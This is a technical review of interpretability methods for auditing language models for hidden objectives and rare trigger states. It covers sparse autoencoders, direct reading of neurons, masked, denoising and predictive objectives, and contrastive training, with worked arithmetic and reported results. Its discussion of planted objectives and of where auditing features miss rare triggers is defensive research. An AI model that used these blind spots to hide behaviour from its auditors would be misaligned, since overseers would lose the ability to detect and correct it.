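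Targeted data changes the calculation far more. If the auditor can collect text in which the state is on for 1 token in 100, the state's value rises a thousandfold and a dictionary of 2,000 features is enough. Consistent with this, Wu and Che found planted objectives with small SAEs trained on a few hundred transcripts. The auditor doesn't need to know the exact trigger, because training only on conversations about company finances, for example, makes every state specific to that subject more common. But the auditor has to guess which subject the fault involves, and a wrong guess removes the state from the data. An auditor with a trusted reference model can also train one dictionary on both models and look for features that only the target model uses.

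### Known concepts and simple baselines

By 2025, researchers had begun to compare SAEs with older methods on practical tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model to include the concept in its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so each one already had a corresponding SAE feature. For the supervised methods, another language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

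One of the simplest competitors was the difference in means:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

The component of an activation along w is its detection score. Adding a multiple of w to the activations steers the model. A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any grade is 0.

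Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

The labels were part of the problem. Instead of using the automatic labels, Jørgensen and Hansen matched Gemma Scope features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the forums, steering then came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. Evidently the dictionaries contained good steering features that the original labels had failed to identify. But results from the 50 best matches show little about a typical feature, and an auditor without labeled data can't pick features this way.

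Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly, on the 113 yes-or-no tasks mentioned earlier. For each task, they trained a classifier on the SAE features (usually 16 or 128) whose average strength differed most between the two classes. To test whether adding SAEs to five standard methods improves results, they picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, with and without the SAE classifier as an option. With plenty of balanced data, they picked the SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it made overall results slightly worse.

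SAEs gave no meaningful advantage when training data were scarce or faulty. The researchers had expected them to help because a few meaningful features ought to be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and training labels of which up to half were wrong. SAEs often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text, for instance when it was in another language. In a task about the phrase "living room", one of the eight features that best separated the classes represented materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature made the classifier slightly more accurate on the changed text.

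Peng and colleagues attribute the losses in detection to the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Its code holds less information than the activation did, so a classifier trained on the activation starts with an advantage. They also report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in 2025 in response to such results. Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction for other reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and now gives more weight to research that can help safety work within about 18 months. The main reasons are recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down.

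### Do SAEs find unknown concepts?

Peng and colleagues argue that these defeats have little bearing on discovery, because detection and steering both start from a concept someone has already named. They add that errors matter less in discovery, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can test the concept directly on text without the feature.

The best example of discovery with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues on which properties of news headlines attract readers. They trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, kept the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe those features. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than those produced by topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful. This is a fair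 comparison for discovery because the other methods also had to come up with concepts.

The headline study differs from an audit in two ways. Its vectors came from a model built to represent text, so the researchers learned about headlines rather than about anything hidden in the model. They also had an engagement figure for every headline, which they could use to identify the relevant features. An auditor searching for an unknown fault has no such data and must inspect every feature in the dictionary or find another way to select them.

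Another of their examples is closer to an audit. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. Experiments that altered those features confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers knew which behaviour to look at, though they couldn't have guessed the mechanism. The study is therefore good evidence that SAEs can help explain a known behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can help find an unknown one.

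Some of the negative results also concern discovery, the search for problems that nobody has specified. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to look for misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets. The SAEs found some, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results. Those methods had access to the datasets' labels, so the finding doesn't rule out an advantage for SAEs where no labels exist.

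The reward-model organism is a more direct test. The SAE trained on generic text missed its hidden objective, while auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the organism's own data. Together with the arithmetic for rare states, this suggests a narrower version of Peng and colleagues' claim, that SAEs are good at finding concepts unknown to the auditor but common in the training text. Many of the faults that auditors worry about are both unknown and rare.

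### Reading the neurons directly

In late 2026 several groups questioned whether auditors need a learned dictionary. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so a layer's neurons already form a dictionary that reconstructs the MLP's output exactly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. The remaining objection was that neurons are polysemantic.

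Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated jobs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of that evidence, now thinks most apparent mixtures come from a neuron gradually extending its original job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as one job.

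At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

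Critics dispute how much this changes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation.

There is also a dispute about how many neurons an auditor would have to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised blocks of one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons that had to stay on. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell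 from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Even if individual neurons are clear, a complete account of one token is therefore far too long to read. An SAE with k = 50 gives an auditor only 50 features per token to read at one layer, but its account is less faithful.

Neurons have a definite advantage over SAE features for rare states because they are already part of the target model and don't have to be learned in a separate training run. If a neuron detects the secret cue, it exists however rarely the cue appears, and the auditor can read the vector it adds from the model's weights without any text. The auditor still has to find that neuron among the roughly 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, and a state that attention writes into the residual stream may have no corresponding neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis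 for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models when the original model was available for comparison. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A neuron that responds mainly to one concept can also respond, more rarely, to another. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and rarely to tornadoes. If a trigger were a neuron's rarer concept, it would hardly appear among the examples that activate the neuron most strongly, and a label based on those examples would leave it out.

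## Masked, denoising and predictive training

An SAE is trained to reproduce the whole activation it receives, so a feature for anything that varies a lot reduces its error, even if that variation is unrelated to the rest of what the model is computing. A network trained with a masked objective can't predict variation that is unrelated to the visible part of the data, so representing that variation doesn't reduce its error.

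Researchers have trained language and image models this way for years, by hiding words in a sentence or patches of a picture. In a target model's activations there are three obvious things to hide:

- **Coordinates.** The network sees some of the 4,096 entries of one activation and predicts the others. This favours anything spread over many entries.
- **Token positions.** The network predicts the activation at one token from the activations at other tokens. This favours whatever lasts, such as the topic or the speaker.
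- **Layers.** The network predicts a token's activation at one layer from its activation at another. The residual stream carries most of the vector forward, so the error mainly reflects what the layers in between have added. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses a small model of such changes between layers to flag inputs from outside a chosen domain, without labels.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a weighted sum of the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. They chose the weights using the current activation itself, so this figure is an upper limit for any forecast that is a weighted sum of those earlier activations. A standard SAE ignores the information a token's activation shares with earlier ones because its loss treats each token separately.

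### A signal shared by two coordinates

The difference between reconstructing and predicting shows up in an activation with only three entries. The first two contain the same signal s, with variance 1, and each also has its own independent noise, with variance 0.5. The third is pure noise with variance 10:

x₁ = s + n₁,  x₂ = s + n₂,  x₃ = n₃

The total variance is 1.5 + 1.5 + 10 = 13. A linear autoencoder with a single feature does the same thing as principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the direction with the largest variance. Here that is the third entry, with a variance of 10. The best direction for the signal weights x₁ and x₂ equally and has a variance of only 2.5. The autoencoder therefore encodes the noise and reaches an FVE of 10/13 ≈ 0.77, although its code contains nothing about s.

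When x₁ is hidden, the network predicts it from x₂ and x₃. x₃ doesn't help, so its best weight is zero. The best weight on x₂ is the covariance of x₁ and x₂ divided by the variance of x₂, or 1/1.5 = 0.67. This reduces the squared error from 1.5 to 1.5 − 1/1.5 = 0.83. Knowing s exactly would still leave an error of 0.5. When x₃ is hidden instead, the error can't fall below 10, so the network can reduce its error only by learning the signal.

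Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, give the general form for a linear autoencoder with one feature. Let r be the feature's direction, with length 1, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the data, and let ρ be the share of coordinates hidden. The gain from choosing r is proportional to

- rᵀΣr for full reconstruction
- ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r for masked prediction

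Masking subtracts diag Σ, which contains each coordinate's variance, because a hidden coordinate can't help to predict itself. This leaves only the correlations between coordinates. In the three-entry example, the noise direction's gain falls from 10 under full reconstruction to 0 under masking. The signal direction's gain falls from 2.5 to 0.25 when half the entries are hidden, but it is now the larger of the two. The masked loss also penalizes reliance on noisy inputs.

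Their theorem extends this to data with many coordinates, one shared direction and noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. As the number of samples n and the number of coordinates d grow at a fixed ratio, the direction that PCA finds becomes unrelated to the shared one under certain conditions on the noise, however large n/d is. A linear masked autoencoder keeps a nonzero alignment with the shared direction once n/d exceeds some finite value. If all coordinates are equally noisy, masking loses this advantage, and their calculations predict that both methods need the same amount of data.

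That exception matters for an audit because many auditors already standardise their activations. Dividing each of the three entries by its standard deviation gives them all a variance of 1, and PCA then finds the signal, which has a variance of 1.67 against 1 for the noise. In a real activation, the unwanted variation also isn't usually confined to single entries. A direction for "this token is a comma" may be spread over thousands of entries, so half of them predict the other half very well, and a network trained to predict hidden entries will learn that direction. Hiding whole tokens should work better against this kind of variation, since whether a token is a comma is harder to predict from its neighbours than from its own remaining entries.

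The number of different masks also affects how much data the method needs. For a weak signal and K fixed masks per sample, Medina Moreira and colleagues predict that the n/d needed to start finding the shared direction is proportional to

1 + (1/K) × [1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1]

With half the coordinates hidden, training with one fixed mask per sample takes twice as much data as training with unlimited fresh masks, while ten fixed masks per sample take only 10% more. With 90% hidden, a single mask takes 5.6 times as much. A medium-sized BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, averaged 62.7 on eight language tasks when trained with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks every time. An auditor who has only a few hundred relevant transcripts should therefore redraw the masks on every pass. This takes almost no extra compute if the masks hide recorded activations,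 but masks that hide words in the input require running the target model again.

No published audit of a language model appears to have used a masked autoencoder in the strict sense of a network that learns to restore masked parts of the activations. The theorem is a reason to try one, but the evidence from language models comes from related methods that hide words in the input, predict a neighbouring passage or add noise.

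### Hiding words while training an SAE

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced each token of the training text with "..." at a probability of 0.3. They ran the target model on the altered text and trained an SAE on the resulting activations with its usual loss. Because the masking changes only the data, the SAE still receives the whole activation and reconstructs all of it, so it doesn't predict anything hidden.

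Training on texts with some words missing is meant to reduce absorption. When some of the words that mark a text as a recipe are missing, the activation at "chocolate" should contain less of the recipe direction, so a chocolate feature that has absorbed that direction fits the activation less well.

The experiments used Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on 500 million tokens, for two small target models. Higher scores in the table mean less absorption, and k is the average number of features active on a token.

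| Target model | Training text | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 80 | k = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Unaltered | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia 160M | Masked | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unaltered | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Masked | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most when the SAE could use only a few features. On Gemma at k = 80 and k = 160, masking made absorption slightly worse. Hiding half of the tokens instead of 30% raised the Pythia score at k = 20 to 89.6, but explained variance was 69.5%, compared with 72.2% without masking.

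The researchers also trained classifiers on the features and tested them on a different kind of text, where SAEs had done badly before. At k = 20, masking improved the average result over eight datasets by about 1.5% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. Classifiers trained directly on the activations still did better. Input masking is easy to add to an SAE, but these gains are too small to make a feature safe to use as a monitor, and none of the tests involved a hidden behaviour.

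### Predicting the neighbouring passage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, changed what the SAE has to output. They reasoned that reconstructing single tokens fills a dictionary with features for particular words and formatting, so they gave the SAE the average activation of a chunk of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. They cut two neighbouring chunks, A and B, from each document and ran the target model on them separately, so that the text of one could not affect the activations of the other.

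Let μ_A and μ_B be the two averages, and f(μ) the SAE's output for the input μ. The three versions differ in their targets:

- **Mean-Chunk** rebuilds its own input, with the loss ‖f(μ_A) − μ_A‖².
- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the neighbour, in both directions. Its loss is ½‖f(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ½‖f(μ_B) − μ_A‖².
- **Joint-Chunk** does both. It rebuilds μ_A with the whole dictionary and predicts μ_B with the first half only. With E for each squared error and b for the error of always answering with the mean, its loss is (E_self/b_self + α E_partner/b_partner)/(1 + α). The weight α was 0.25 in the main runs.

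Cross-Chunk is the closest to masked prediction, but it hides a whole passage. Comparing it with Mean-Chunk separates the effect of prediction from that of averaging.

All the SAEs were trained on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, using the same billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The activations have 4,096 entries, and each SAE had 65,536 features and used 128 of them on average. The comparison included a standard BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, which is also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar codes. Both work on single tokens.

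A neighbouring passage is fairly predictable. An ordinary network without sparsity reached an FVE of 0.677 when predicting one chunk's average from the other's. Joint-Chunk reached 0.670, so its sparse code lost almost nothing that the ordinary network could use.

The first test measured how many features represent a meaning rather than a surface pattern. For each of 1,000 random features, a language model reviewed ten strong examples from different documents. A feature passed if at least six examples shared a concept and no simple rule, such as a fixed phrase, explained the pattern. The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for the BatchTopK SAE. Mean-Chunk only reconstructs its input, so this doubling comes from averaging rather than prediction.

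Prediction helped more with retrieval. The test was to find a chunk's neighbour among 749 candidates of equal length, using only the similarity of their codes. The two chunks shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right candidate in its top five 77.0% of the time, against 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk was trained on a similar task, so this result is better evidence that the training worked than that its features would suit an audit.

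Wang and colleagues tested whether SAE features could detect backtracking, where a text describes giving up one plan and trying another. For each SAE, they picked the feature that best detected backtracking in one set of passages. They then rewrote other passages to keep the backtracking but remove telltale words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features of both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The detection threshold allowed false alarms on up to 5% of ordinary documents, so the token-level features did no better than chance.

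But the rewriting also removed the words that the token-level features had responded to, so the test was harder for those SAEs by design. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the best detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning. The results are less extreme on a combined score for all five, which averages the share of reasoning passages without cue words that the feature detected and the share of passages with cue words but no reasoning that it correctly ignored. The BatchTopK SAE scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%, while Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0% with three other values of α. A feature that never responded to anything would score 50%.

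The chunk-level SAEs may also have had too little data. A billion tokens made about 2.5 million pairs of chunks, so the SAEs learned from about 5 million averages. Ghosh and colleagues found very few reproducible features in a token-level SAE trained at that scale. Averages vary less than single tokens and may need fewer examples, but the same check against a second SAE is advisable.

For an audit, the choice between these versions depends on how long the suspected behaviour lasts. A persistent state would survive the averaging and help to predict the next chunk, so Cross-Chunk could learn a feature for it. A trigger confined to one chunk doesn't help predict the neighbouring chunk, so Cross-Chunk doesn't need a feature for it. Cross-Chunk also may not learn a separate feature for a habit that always goes with a topic. If the target model pursues a hidden objective in every recipe, the feature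 "recipe" already predicts the objective's effect on the neighbouring chunk, and the SAE doesn't need another feature for the objective.

### Adding noise to the whole activation

A denoising objective adds a little noise to every coordinate instead of removing some of them completely. As with masking, the network can use relations between coordinates to recover the original values. But each noisy coordinate still carries information about its own original value, and in the three-entry example this brings back the preference for large variance.

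For denoising, we add noise of variance 1 to all three entries and estimate the originals. For x₃, the noisy copy alone reduces the error from 10 to 0.91. For x₁, it reduces the error from 1.5 to 0.60, and also using the noisy x₂ only lowers it to 0.52. A network with room for just one feature therefore does best by encoding x₃, as PCA did.

The denoising model that Luo and colleagues trained on Llama activations avoids that choice because it has no bottleneck. It is wider than the activations, and its aim is to learn how they are distributed, not to compress them. Training draws an activation z₀, random noise ε and a noise level t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

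z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The network receives z_t and t, and learns to predict the difference u = ε − z₀ with squared error. A good estimate of u also gives a good estimate of the clean activation, because z₀ = z_t − tu. After training, the network can generate artificial activations by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. The network consists of MLP blocks and handles one token at a time, so it has no information about context.

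To see whether the artificial activations resemble real ones, the researchers used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means m and covariance matrices Σ of two sets:

FD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

On Llama 8B, the denoising model scored 5.93 (lower is better), while two sets of real activations scored 2.60. Reconstructions from an existing SAE scored 6.91, even though the SAE started from real activations and the denoising model started from noise. On Llama 1B, enlarging the denoising model from 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters improved its score from 0.68 to 0.53, compared with 1.99 for an SAE. These scores are weak evidence about rare states because each set held only 50,000 activations, so a trigger that is on for 1 token in 100,000 would probably not appear in it.

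The denoising model can also serve as a kind of autoencoder. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, denoised them in 20 steps and put them back into Llama 8B. As mentioned earlier, this raised prediction loss about a quarter as much as the SAE did. The same denoising also helps with steering, where adding a strong direction tends to make the model's text repetitive or garbled. Denoising the altered activation made the text more fluent for the same amount of the intended concept.

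Larger training runs give steadily better results. On Llama 1B the loss followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Halving the distance to the floor of 0.52 takes about 60 times as much computation. The largest run was still about 0.24 above the floor by this formula. If it was also the longest, at 5.6 days, halving that gap would keep the same GPU busy for 11 months. The largest denoising model already has three times as many parameters as the language model it describes, and it covers only one layer. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) has since applied the method to models of protein sequences, where the target models are smaller.

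The denoising model's own activations, which Luo and colleagues call meta-neurons, can serve as features. They tested how well a single meta-neuron could detect a concept, using the 113 yes-or-no tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Features of Llama 8B | Best single feature | All features together |
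|---|---|---|
| Denoising model | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MLP neurons | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Residual stream entries | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| SAE | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Used together, the meta-neurons detect concepts no better than the raw activations, which already contained the information. The denoising model gathers more of that information into single numbers, which is what an auditor who reads features one by one needs. The number of features doesn't explain the result, since the SAE had more of them (about 131,000, against 98,000 for the denoising model). The neurons again did better than the SAE, which fits recent arguments for reading neurons directly.

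The test used labels to choose the best feature for each task, though, so it gives little evidence of how easily an auditor could spot a suspicious meta-neuron without knowing the concept. The features also varied in clarity, with an AUC of 0.99 for the best baseball feature but only 0.74 for the best contradiction feature. Unlike an SAE feature, a meta-neuron has no fixed direction in the activation, so an auditor can't simply add or subtract a vector to test it.

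### When many continuations are plausible

Predicting activations with squared error has a weakness that matters more for text than for images. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, start from the fact that the best prediction under squared error is the average of all the possible answers, weighted by their probability. Suppose that a sentence can continue in two equally likely ways, and that the hidden activation is at +1 along some direction in one case and at −1 in the other. The best prediction is 0, which matches neither. With z for the hidden target and ẑ for the prediction, the loss splits into two parts:

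E‖ẑ − z‖² = E‖ẑ − E[z | context]‖² + E[Var(z | context)]

Better training can shrink the first part, but the second remains as long as the targets stay the same. The second part is usually small for missing image patches, because the surroundings determine most of their content, but it is often larger for missing words.

Dinh and Vo tested a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) on images and text. A JEPA learns to predict its own representation of the hidden part of an input instead of the part itself. They trained one version on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 English sentences. The image version trained stably, but the text version learned little about the hidden words and then collapsed, with its representations of new text shrinking to fewer than two effective dimensions. In a separate comparison on 3 million sentences, the text version scored 50% at telling positive from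 negative film reviews, no better than chance. BERT, which predicts a probability for every possible word, scored 82%.

In a JEPA, the targets come from a network that is itself learning, so it can lower its loss by making all targets alike. An audit avoids that kind of collapse because its targets are the activations of a finished model, which stay fixed. Averaging is still a problem, though. A network that predicts single activations will blend alternatives that the target model keeps separate, so a hidden behaviour that occurs in only some of them will be faint in the prediction.

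Among the methods that work on activations, Cross-Chunk reduces the problem by predicting the average of a passage, where many of the differences between possible wordings cancel out. The denoising model also uses squared error, but reduces the problem by removing noise in small steps. Early on, many clean activations are consistent with the noisy one, so the prediction is close to their average. As the noise shrinks, fewer candidates remain, and the last steps settle on one. Dinh and Vo recommend objectives that keep the alternatives distinct, including contrastive ones, which only require the right answer to score higher than the wrong ones.

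### A trigger that the context does not predict

Masking and noise don't make learning the rare trigger state from the earlier example any more useful for reducing the training loss. Learning it helps on only 1 token in 100,000, as it does for an SAE, and only if the visible part of the data contains the state. Whether or not it does, the code will probably leave the state out.

The state may still be detectable from the prediction error. If a network predicts each activation from the preceding tokens and explains 80% of the variance, the most that Lubana and colleagues found for a weighted sum, its squared error is normally 20% of the variance. When the trigger switches on without warning, it adds its 5% and the error rises to 25%. That is an increase of a quarter, while the squared distance from the mean rises by only a twentieth. If the network explains just half of the variance, the error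 rises by a tenth, so the advantage depends on how accurate the predictions are.

It helps that the state is rare. If the trigger were common in the training text, the network could learn to predict the state from it, and the prediction error would disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues use the same principle when they finetune a reference model to match the target's activations only on harmless text, so that mismatches are largest where the hidden behaviour runs.

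A lasting state raises the prediction error at the first affected token. Later tokens have the state in their context, so a network that carries information forward from recent activations will predict it, and the error returns to normal while the state is still on. An auditor who looks only at the error would see when the behaviour begins but could mistake the rest of the transcript for ordinary text. The method that Lubana and colleagues propose would help, because it splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a new part orthogonal to it, and the auditor can examine both.

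Luo and colleagues suggest that a high denoising loss could flag unusual activations, but they didn't test this. Their model would probably give a weaker signal than a prediction from context, because its input includes a noisy copy of the affected activation. If the variance were spread evenly over all directions and the input were half activation and half noise, the model would recover about half of the vector that the trigger adds, even if it had never learned the triggered state. The remaining error from the trigger would be 1.25% of the variance, compared with 5% for a prediction from context. However, ordinary surprises, such as a new name or a sudden change of subject, also raise the error of a prediction from context, and they are far more common than triggers.

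## Contrastive training

In contrastive training, a network only has to make the codes of paired activations more similar to each other than to the codes of other activations. This avoids the blurring that squared error causes. The main decision is which activations to pair, because the network learns to leave out of the codes whatever differs between them.

### The InfoNCE loss

The most widely used contrastive loss is InfoNCE. Let z be the code of one activation, z⁺ the code of its partner (the positive), and z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on the codes of unrelated activations (the negatives), which usually come from the same training batch. With s for cosine similarity and τ for a constant called the temperature,

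loss = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner from all the candidates. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and there are two negatives, each with similarity 0.1. Each negative contributes exp(1) ≈ 2.7 to the denominator. A positive with similarity 0.9 contributes exp(9) ≈ 8,103, so the loss is about 0.0007. If the positive's similarity is only 0.3, it contributes exp(3) ≈ 20, and the loss rises to about 0.24. The gradient pulling the pair together is proportional to the total probability of the wrong candidates, so it is about 300 times stronger in the second case. Training at this temperature therefore does little to pull a pair closer once it is clearly closer than the negatives.

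Without negatives, the network could collapse by giving every activation the same code. Negatives penalize this. If all codes are identical, the true partner is no more likely than either of the two negatives, so the loss is log 3 ≈ 1.10.

Negatives chosen at random will sometimes be in the same class as the activation. For example, two recipes in one batch count as negatives, so training pushes their codes apart. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared a close variant of InfoNCE with a version that uses labels to remove such false negatives. They proved that for C classes of equal size the two losses differ by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)), which is 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.007 for 1,000. Because this bound holds for any division of the data into C equal classes, it can't explain which classes the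 network will learn, which depends largely on how activations are paired.

### What each kind of pair leaves out

InfoNCE trains an encoder to identify an activation's partner among a set of candidates. For an activation h, the loss is lowest when each candidate h′ gets a weight proportional to p(h′ | h)/p(h′), which measures how much more likely h′ is as the partner of h than as a random activation. If two activations have the same distribution of partners, their optimal weights are also the same, so the encoder can give them the same code without increasing the loss.

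Contrastive training removes information that varies independently between the members of a pair. It also removes information that all the activations share, since that doesn't help to tell a partner from a negative. If a model pursued a hidden objective in every response, and the auditor trained only on activations from those responses, the objective would be just as present in the negatives as in the partners, so the code could omit it.

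| Pair | What the code can keep | What it tends to leave out | Human knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring tokens | Topic, speaker, lasting states | Details of single words, brief states | None about the text's content |
| Paraphrases | Meaning | Wording and style | A judgement that two texts mean the same |
| A statement and its negation | Subject matter | Truth | The choice of truth as the property of interest |
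| One token at two layers | What both layers represent | What only one of them represents | None |
| One text in two models | What both models represent | What only one of them represents | The choice of a second model |

Building training pairs from paraphrases and negations requires someone to supply the concept, even though nobody labels individual activations. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have that concept, so the method is no longer label-free for this purpose. Using a language model to write the paraphrases only transfers the judgement to that model. Paraphrasing is also risky when a secret phrase triggers the behaviour. If the paraphrase drops the phrase, the trigger state is active in only one member of the pair, and training removes it from the learned representation.

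Training on pairs that need no such judgement can also remove what the auditor is looking for from the code. In the reward-model organism, the general idea of reward-model bias was visible just before the model's midpoint but not at later layers, so pairing a layer where it was visible with a later one would tend to remove it from the code. Pairing the target model with a normal one is worse, because the code then leaves out what is peculiar to the target. The auditor would have to study the pairs that fail to match instead of the code.

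### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tested contrastive training on language models most directly by pairing neighbouring tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) observe that the meaning of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. They therefore reserve 20% of an SAE's features for high-level information, which should stay similar from one token to the next, and leave the other 80%, the low-level features, free to change.

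The high-level features have to rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, and the full dictionary then has to rebuild it with their help, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. The contrastive term applies only to the high-level features. For a batch of N tokens, let zᵢ be the high-level code of token i and zᵢ′ that of the token just before it:

loss = Σᵢ (‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ(high)‖² + ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖²) + α L

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ] − (1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zⱼ, zᵢ′) ]

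The two halves of L apply InfoNCE in opposite directions, from each token to the one before it and back. The weight α was 1, and L has no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. Because SAE codes have no negative entries, their similarities lie between 0 and 1, and a perfect match gets at most 2.7 times the weight of a complete mismatch. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, each half of L is 6.9 under collapse and can fall only to about 5.9. The pull on matching pairs therefore never fades as it does at a temperature of 0.1. Bhalla and colleagues note that the standard loss may not suit such codes and suggest a simpler approximation for future work.

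Temporal, standard and Matryoshka SAEs were trained on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features each, 20 of them active per token on average. Classifiers were then trained on the SAEs' codes for exam questions to predict the subject of the question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE's codes gave clearly better predictions of the subject and the question than the other SAEs' codes, with little or no loss on part of speech.

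Reconstruction was slightly worse than with a standard BatchTopK SAE, with an FVE of 0.94 against 0.95 on Pythia and 0.75 against 0.76 on Gemma. Absorption was about the same as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training needs the previous token's activation for every token, so the same memory fits smaller batches.

The researchers tested two changes to the training on Pythia. Pairing each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of its immediate neighbour, raised accuracy at identifying the question by 0.11 and lowered accuracy on part of speech by 0.10. More distant pairs thus left less grammatical information in the code. Dropping the negatives and only penalising the squared difference between neighbouring codes lowered accuracy by 0.07 on subject and 0.10 on question. The code didn't collapse completely, presumably because the high-level features still had to rebuild the activation.

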